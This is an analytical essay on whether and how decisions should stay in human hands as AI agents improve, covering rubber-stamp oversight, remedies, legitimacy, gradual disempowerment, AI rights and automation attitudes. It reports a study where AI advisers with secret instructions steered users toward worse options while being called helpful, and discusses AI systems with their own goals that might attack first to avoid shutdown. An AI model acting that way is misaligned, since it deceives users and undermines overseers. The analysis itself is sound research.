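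### Other evidence on human oversight

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to check what government algorithms recommended. Research at the time suggested that people mostly could not do this well, and that they followed bad advice, overrode good advice and sometimes added their own biases. Green argued that such policies could do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use, and that agencies should have to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it.

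Later experiments with newer systems mostly support him. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job applicants with help from a simulated AI. People chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its advice in about 90% of cases. A law requiring a human to make the final choice would have done little for the applicants who lost out.

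Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advisers with a hidden aim, published in September 2026 by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI. Some of the AIs had secret instructions to promote a worse option. Those AIs raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, and in the financial decisions they moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points. Unlike the farming study, this one had a best answer, so people were worse off for listening. Yet in the financial decisions 87% called the AI with a hidden aim helpful, and 79% said the same of a version that also used known persuasion techniques, so users' satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to α.

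Records of ordinary work look more reassuring. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. But the analysts in the farming study also appeared to be choosing, and whoever states a decision in a transcript may not have shaped it. Choices about how to do the work can also matter a great deal, as the cooperative's measure of productivity did.

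A person who approves decisions without controlling them may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They received much of the blame, although automation had given them little practice in flying that way.

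When a rule reserves a decision for humans so that somebody answers for it, the person who answers may not have actually made the decision. A company can satisfy such a rule by hiring a clerk to sign 200 dismissals a day. The dismissed workers then know whom to complain about, but the clerk could not have judged their cases, and the people who set up the process stay hidden. It is fair to make someone answer for a decision only if they had the means to decide differently.

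### Four remedies

People could form their own view before they see the AI's proposal. In an experiment with 199 people, "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways of making people think first, including asking for their answer before showing the AI's. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explaining the AI's advice did, though people liked the most effective designs least. But many of the analysts in the farming study gave up a view they already held when the agent disagreed. Writing down first views may be most useful for letting someone else see how often the AI changed them.

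According to IT之家, the farming study's researchers suggested that the agent could ask for the user's position first or present the best case for both sides. People may welcome some disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants who asked for advice tended to choose an AI that argued against the decision their values favoured, as long as it appealed to those values. An objection based on a person's own values may help them think, but it may also be the easiest way to persuade them.

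A company could test whether people catch errors by planting bad proposals among the real ones. This would have revealed little about the farming study's analysts, because none of their options was an error. For choices like theirs, a company could copy the study's experiment. When it would accept either of two options, it could flip a coin to decide which one the agent argues for, then count how often people follow the agent. A rate near 50% would suggest that people choose for themselves, and one near 86% that the agent is choosing. The company would have to tell people that it runs such tests and exclude any choice it wouldn't want to leave to a coin.

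*Fewer reserved decisions.* Suppose the bookshop's owner reserves ten decisions like the choice of a new line of goods, and each hour spent on one makes the next hour more tiring. With the same formula applied to the total effort, the owner learns enough to decide in only about 1.5% of cases, and the strong agent effectively decides 94% of the time. Cutting the list to one decision lowers the agent's share only to 81%, so it also matters which decisions are on the list. If the owner keeps a decision on which α is 0.3, and knows this, the agent's share falls to 27%. The decisions most worth reserving are those on which the owner and the agent are likely to want different things.

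*Time and staff to refuse.* Aghion and Tirole show that a principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a decision when it is urgent. One of their examples is company directors who first see the annual report when it is too late to do anything but approve it. AI agents increase this pressure because they work so fast. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which makes careful review look like a delay.

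Reviewers also need skills that they may lose by relying on AI. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it afterwards, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres introduced it. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the fall. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* makes keeping such abilities one of five conditions for legitimate delegation. US agencies must keep expertise in their critical functions for much the same reason.

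Written reasons are an easier safeguard to put in place, but a weak one. An organization could ask for them both when people agree with an AI and when they refuse, so that agreeing no longer takes less effort. In the farming study, however, most analysts gave the agent's reasons as their own.

Time and staff matter most of the four, because the other three depend on people who are able to investigate, but they are also the most expensive. In the bookshop, the owner spent about $2,300 to check a strong agent thoroughly on a single $10,000 decision, which is a reason to pay for such checking only for decisions that a person really has to make.

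### What the right is worth to someone who always agrees

A person who has approved every proposal may still be in control. Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring real authority by counting refusals, because a subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. Suppose two bookshop owners have never turned down a proposal from their agents. One has made it clear that the shop will not sell celebrity memoirs, so the agent never suggests them. The other doesn't know what the agent leaves out. If both owners changed their minds about memoirs, only the first owner's decision would be sure to change what the shop sells.

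The model also gives a value for the right to decide. With the strong agent and α at 0.9, an owner who keeps the right expects $8,655 and one who gives it up irrevocably expects $8,563, so the right is worth only $92. If α is 0.3 and the owner knows it, the right is worth about $2,540. If the owner wrongly believes that α is 0.9, it is still worth about $920, because even occasional checks catch some bad choices. The right therefore works like insurance, since most of its value comes from cases where the agent's goals turn out to differ from the owner's.

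A person's right to refuse a decision gives no protection if they can no longer use it. British monarchs still have the formal right to refuse assent to a law, but none has done so since 1708, and a refusal now would probably cause a constitutional crisis. The owner of a bookshop run by an AI agent could also lose the practical ability to refuse, without anyone intending it, once the staff, the suppliers and the bank all assumed that the owner would approve whatever the agent proposed.

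These calculations include only the owner's earnings, not the value of choosing for its own sake, which may be why someone opened a bookshop instead of a more profitable business. An owner who values choosing can rationally investigate more than is optimal in the model. An owner who doesn't may leave everything to the agent, and Aghion and Tirole distinguish this deliberate restraint from rubber-stamping. In either case, the owner still owns the shop and bears the loss if the agent chooses badly.

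A manager who hears a dismissed worker's appeal has the power to overturn the dismissal for the worker's sake, and cannot choose on the worker's behalf to leave that power unused. If the manager approves every dismissal without looking into it, workers lose the review they were legally entitled to, even if the AI was right every time.

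## Which reservations would survive an AI that decides better

Losing a human review wrongs a worker only if the worker has a claim to one. If the review existed solely because the AI made mistakes, a better AI would end the claim. The table compares the eight cases on four questions.

| Decision | Whose right is it? | May the holder waive it? | What do humans keep? | What would a better AI leave? |
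|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a Delaware AI company | The member's | By selling the company, not by agreement with the agent | The decision | All of it |
| Managing a corporation as a director | Probably creditors', employees' and the public's | No | The decision; shareholders mostly have a veto | Shareholders' votes, and perhaps a person to punish |
| Training and releasing AI models | The owners'; for some releases, also the public's | Owners may delegate, but cannot waive the public's claim | The decision; the public has at most a veto | The owners' goals and the public's conditions |
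| Dismissal | The worker's | Rarely | The decision or a review | A review |
| Use of personal data | The person's whom the data describe | One use at a time | The decision, or only an objection | All of it |
| Publication | The publisher's | Yes, but not the claims of readers or people it names | The decision | Authority to speak, and someone to answer for the text |
| Use of force | People's in danger; for war, the public's | The attacking state may not | Anything from each shot to the limits of a mission | Control of deployment and nuclear weapons; each shot is in dispute |
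| Acts of government | The public's | Only through its legislature | The decision | All of it, unless the legislature changes the rule |

An AI that decides better changes little when the person who holds the right to a decision also makes it. Members of an AI-run company decide on their own behalf, as do people whose consent a company needs to use their data. Directors, line managers and military commanders mostly decide about other people, under rules that exist largely for those people's benefit. Something less than a human decision may satisfy those people's right.

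### Testing five grounds for reservation

Suppose an AI agent decides more accurately than any available person. Independent examiners have verified that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues only its principal's goals, and an insurer will pay for any damage it does. Nobody can yet verify alignment, but the assumption helps separate five grounds for reserving decisions for humans.

If an AI were proven to decide better, *unverified trust* would no longer be a reason to reserve decisions for humans. Most human approvals at AI companies and most of the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons rest on that reason, so the case for them would largely disappear too. Somebody other than the AI would still have to accept the proof and have the power to withdraw that acceptance if the proof turned out to be wrong.

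*The need for someone who can be held liable* would shrink. If the agent makes one harmful mistake in 10,000 decisions, and each mistake costs $50,000, the expected cost is $5 a decision, which an insurer could cover. Courts also punish people to deter greed and carelessness, but a verified agent would have neither, and courts could still punish anyone who gave it a criminal goal. People harmed by a decision would still want someone to hear their complaint and put things right. One person with the power to reverse decisions could handle many such complaints, so this need would support a right of appeal.

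*The claims of the person affected* depend on whose decision it is. Consent to the use of a medical history belongs to the patient, however accurate the agent is. A dismissal is the employer's decision, but the worker has a claim to a fair hearing and an answer. A verified agent could give the hearing, so again only an appeal would need to go to a person. The dead cannot appeal, so the dignity argument would still reserve the whole decision to kill for humans.

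*Public legitimacy* would still be a reason for humans to choose the rules, but a weaker reason for humans to apply them. If the legislature could repeal any permission it gave the agent, the public would have something like a standing veto. The legislature could not handle a decision to go to war this way, because no earlier rule settles whether a country should fight.

*The principal's right to set ends* would survive intact. The idea of an AI that decides better depends on this right, since an agent cannot pursue its principal's goals until the principal has some. But this right is also the easiest to give away, so principals might not use it, even though the best possible AI could not remove it.

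### The argument that authority should follow results

The strongest opposing view is that people should not accept worse decisions in order to keep them in human hands. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued that American agencies could lawfully use machine learning even to decide cases and make rules. In a shorter summary, they listed the gains as greater accuracy, less human bias and more efficiency, though they wanted officials to keep ways of engaging empathically with the public.

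Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, went further and suggested that algorithms might serve democratic accountability better than current practice does, because an algorithm needs an explicit objective that others can inspect, while an official with discretion can quietly follow a private view of what the law should achieve. By this argument, people who want control over their officials have a reason to replace some of them with algorithms. Both authors would have officials delegate to machines wherever that produced better results, but neither proposes that machines hold authority of their own.

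Bail is the best example. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, relying heavily on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues) compared judges with an algorithm, using records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court.

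In simulations, following the algorithm would have cut crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without raising crime. "Crime" in the main New York estimates meant failing to appear in court, but every other category of crime also fell, including violent crime. The share of African Americans and Hispanics in jail could fall significantly at the same time. In a city that jails 10,000 people before trial, a 42% cut would let 4,200 of them go home, many of whom would otherwise lose jobs or housing while legally innocent.

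Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, used this study in "Algorithms, Correcting Biases" (2019) to argue that algorithms can remove errors that experience does not. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they jailed low-risk defendants accused of serious offences and released high-risk ones accused of minor offences. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since described how different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and how the same judge can vary from day to day. Aziz Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision is most appealing in a case like this.

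Much of the gain can be lost if judges still make the final decision. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a simple risk score. Megan Stevenson found in "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018) that releases rose only slightly and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The New York gains come from simulations, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases. Even if their estimates are exactly right, someone must still choose whether to use the algorithm to reduce crime, jail fewer people or do some of both. That choice depends on how many nights in jail are justified to prevent one missed court date or one robbery. The results-based view gives a strong reason to take the prediction away from judges,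 but no reason to take this choice away from the public. Sunstein himself argues that making such trade-offs visible is an advantage of algorithms.

### Lazar's reply from legitimacy

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) applies three tests to anyone who governs others: what they use power for, how they use it, and who they are. Good results satisfy only the first test. Power must also follow public rules that people can contest, and the people subject to it must have authorized whoever holds it. Lazar thinks that competence alone doesn't give someone the right to govern, and that people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) makes the same point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The company created the board by itself, so in Lazar's view the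 board lacks authority to govern, however well it decides.

Lazar accepts the objection that a sick person would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain, but argues that medicine is a special case. Trials can verify the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients have the same interests. These conditions are often missing when a state or platform governs people. One of Lazar's examples is bail, where there is no fact against which to check a prediction about someone who stays in jail.

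Much of this objection would not apply to the imagined agent, since its accuracy and loyalty are both verified, but the agent would still need authorization. Lazar compares a community that relies on a system it cannot understand to a person who makes every choice by horoscope. Even if those choices turn out well, that person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand.

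This argument allows AI to make some decisions. For example, a legislature could adopt a bail algorithm, publish its objective and let defendants challenge the results. Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether such a system has proper authority, but need not understand all its mathematics. The argument would conflict with the results-based view only if an informed public refused a much better algorithm. Lazar gives good grounds for the public's right to refuse, but they do not show that refusing would be wise, and they would be little comfort to a defendant who stayed in jail because of the refusal.

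### What a series of better decisions could add up to

People may also lose influence even when each separate decision turns out well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI does this work better, each replacement can be sensible while people as a group lose the means to make institutions serve them.

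The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. It depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less need to give them a say. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

Verifying each agent would not solve this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift could continue even if every system did what its users asked, because the pressure comes from competition between firms and between states. Comparing human and AI decisions one at a time, as the bail study does, would not detect the drift. Ownership may be a weak safeguard too. The paper cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but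 still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument is a forecast about whole societies, so the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence on bail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Unemployment or political unrest might interrupt that progress, or voters might use their power before they lost it. Still, even an uncertain forecast can justify caution about changes that people could not reverse.

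The risk that a government stops depending on its citizens is a stronger reason to keep some reservations than others. Requiring a human signature on each bail decision would do little to prevent that compared with keeping human control over taxes, elections and the police. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems, so even they do not want humans to make every important decision unaided.

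### If AI systems could hold rights and answer in court

So far the AI has been only a delegate. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems their own rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They imagine systems that have goals of their own and are powerful enough to threaten people. If people can switch such a system off or take whatever it produces, it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to attack before it does. With these rights in place, each side could expect to gain more from years of trade than from a fight. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

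An AI that owned property could pay damages and fines, so it could answer for its decisions without an outside insurer. This would further weaken the liability argument, and with it the case for human directors. It is harder to say whether such an AI could sincerely apologize to someone it had dismissed, because that depends on its internal states as well as its property.

Rights of this kind would not give an AI authority over other people's decisions. A customer has rights to property and contract but may not choose the bookshop's purpose, and neither could an AI with the same rights. The owner could still dismiss the agent, as with a human manager. Today the owner may also delete it, but the law might treat dismissal and deletion as separate acts if the agent had rights of its own. Voting rights, which are not part of this proposal, would change far more. An agent that could copy itself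 a million times could outvote a city, so the public would first have to decide who counts as a member of the public.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for systems that fail the test used above. A verified agent that pursued only its principal's goals would have no use for wages and no motive to attack. The proposal also conflicts with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which lists limits on AI ownership of assets among its possible remedies. Owning property might give a single AI a reason to keep the peace, but it might also speed up the transfer of wealth from people to AI systems.

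### Which jobs Americans would keep for humans

In "Performance or Principle" (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections in principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated ten, which gave about 25 ratings per occupation. Participants first considered AI's current capabilities, then imagined an AI that did the job's core tasks better than humans and at a much lower cost, according to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026).

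With current AI, there was majority support for automating 30% of the occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, that rose to 58%. Friis and Riley also measured moral objections by averaging participants' answers to seven questions about whether using AI in the job was wrong however well it performed. About 12% of occupations drew a clear moral objection. At least 30% therefore had neither majority support for automation, even with the better and cheaper AI, nor a clear moral objection to it.

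In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges and hearing officers, who decide disputes between people and government agencies, scored 5.62. Their job is to exercise public authority, whereas most of the other jobs near the top involve care or faith.

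The survey supports the distinction between reasons that lapse once AI decides better and reasons that persist, but it does not separate them perfectly. Participants imagined an AI that was better and cheaper but not necessarily trustworthy, so some who still objected may have doubted its loyalty. An occupation also combines many decisions, and the academics and communications professionals Downes and colleagues interviewed drew lines within their own jobs. One lecturer accepted AI's help with a lecture's key points but would not let it write the whole lecture.

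Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* advises companies to keep human contact in morally sensitive tasks and to present AI as an aid rather than a replacement. This is sensible advice for gaining acceptance of AI, but a company could follow it and still let the AI make the decisions while a person delivered them.

### What people pay to keep a decision

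In the Aghion-Tirole model, a right to decide is worth only what it adds to the holder's earnings. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right beyond that. Each participant acting as a principal could keep a decision or leave it to another participant, the agent. Whoever decided chose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely.

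The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which they would delegate. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. Later, the researchers presented each option as an ordinary lottery, with its odds and payments unchanged, and measured the guaranteed sum it was worth to the principal. A principal who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, the lottery from delegation was worth about 17% more, which means principals turned down about $117 to keep a decision worth $100.

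*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) reports experiments in France and Japan, where participants in both countries valued control for its own sake. The only significant motive was self-reliance, rather than power over others or independence from them. If this holds generally, people would also pay to keep decisions from a machine that does not try to dominate them. But the experiments involved small decisions in a laboratory, and people might pay much more to keep a decision as important as choosing a career and nothing to keep one as minor as choosing a printer.

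### Why attitudes do not establish a right

The price someone would pay to make a decision shows how much they want to make it, but not whether they have a right to. A manager might pay more than a worker would to control the worker's medical records, but that wouldn't give the manager a right to control them, because they describe the worker. Surveys have the same limit, since people can object strongly to something they have no right to prevent. In the nineteenth century, many Americans found life insurance repugnant because it put a price on death, but few people now think that gave them a right to stop others from buying it.

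Some objections to AI may also protect people who already have good jobs. Friis and Riley found that the occupations the public wants to shield tend to pay more and to employ a larger share of white workers and women. A rule based on those attitudes could worsen racial and economic inequality.

Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post about a paper by de Mello and colleagues, is harsher on the objectors. People who saw AI in more moral terms used it less, even when it would have benefited them. A one-standard-deviation rise in their moral score predicted a 42% drop in use. The post treats their practical arguments as cover for a feeling that does not respond to consequences. That may be true of many of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who rightly opposes slavery, however much it raises output, is also ignoring consequences.

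People's attitudes can still matter to a right. If a decision belongs to someone, their wish to keep it is reason enough. Voters who find an automated judge repugnant may also ask their legislature to ban it. The ban would have authority that a survey lacks, even one showing a much larger majority, because it was enacted through a fair process and later voters could repeal it.

### Slow human decisions in a fast market

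An organization may have every right to reserve a decision for humans and still be unable to stay in business if it does. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI more control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Suppose two wholesalers start at the same size and reinvest all their profits. One lets AI agents run everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other waits for human approvals and grows by 7%. After 20 years, the first is about 74% larger. If customers buy only from the cheapest supplier, the second may close long before then.

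Competition puts much more pressure on some of these decisions than on others. An owner loses almost nothing by spending one day a year considering what the shop is for, but a company that requires a person to approve every price change may lose customers within a week. Competition also weakens people's skills, because firms have less reason to train them for work they expect to automate.

Owners and customers can also protect a reservation, even where the law doesn't. An owner's right to set a firm's goals includes the right to earn less, and a family firm without outside investors can keep doing so as long as it covers its costs. Some customers will pay more for a therapy practice or newspaper with people in charge. These protections are weakest when a reservation is meant to benefit someone other than the owner or the customer. A worker's right of appeal costs the employer money and gives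 customers nothing they can see, so an employer that offers it voluntarily is at a disadvantage against competitors that don't.

A common rule removes that disadvantage. Germany requires most shops to close on Sundays, so a shop that gives its staff the day off does not lose trade to the shop next door. It may still lose some to online sellers, and a national rule reserving decisions for humans could have the same weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI, the strongest economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. They consider international coordination necessary and expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies that grow rich through automation can also spend money to change the law.

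Law is therefore necessary to protect many of the claims that belong to workers, the public or people in danger, but it may not be enough. Whether companies comply will depend partly on which decisions the law reserves for people. A company has little to gain by evading a rule that covers a few rare decisions, but it would save a great deal of money by evading one that required human approval of every price change.
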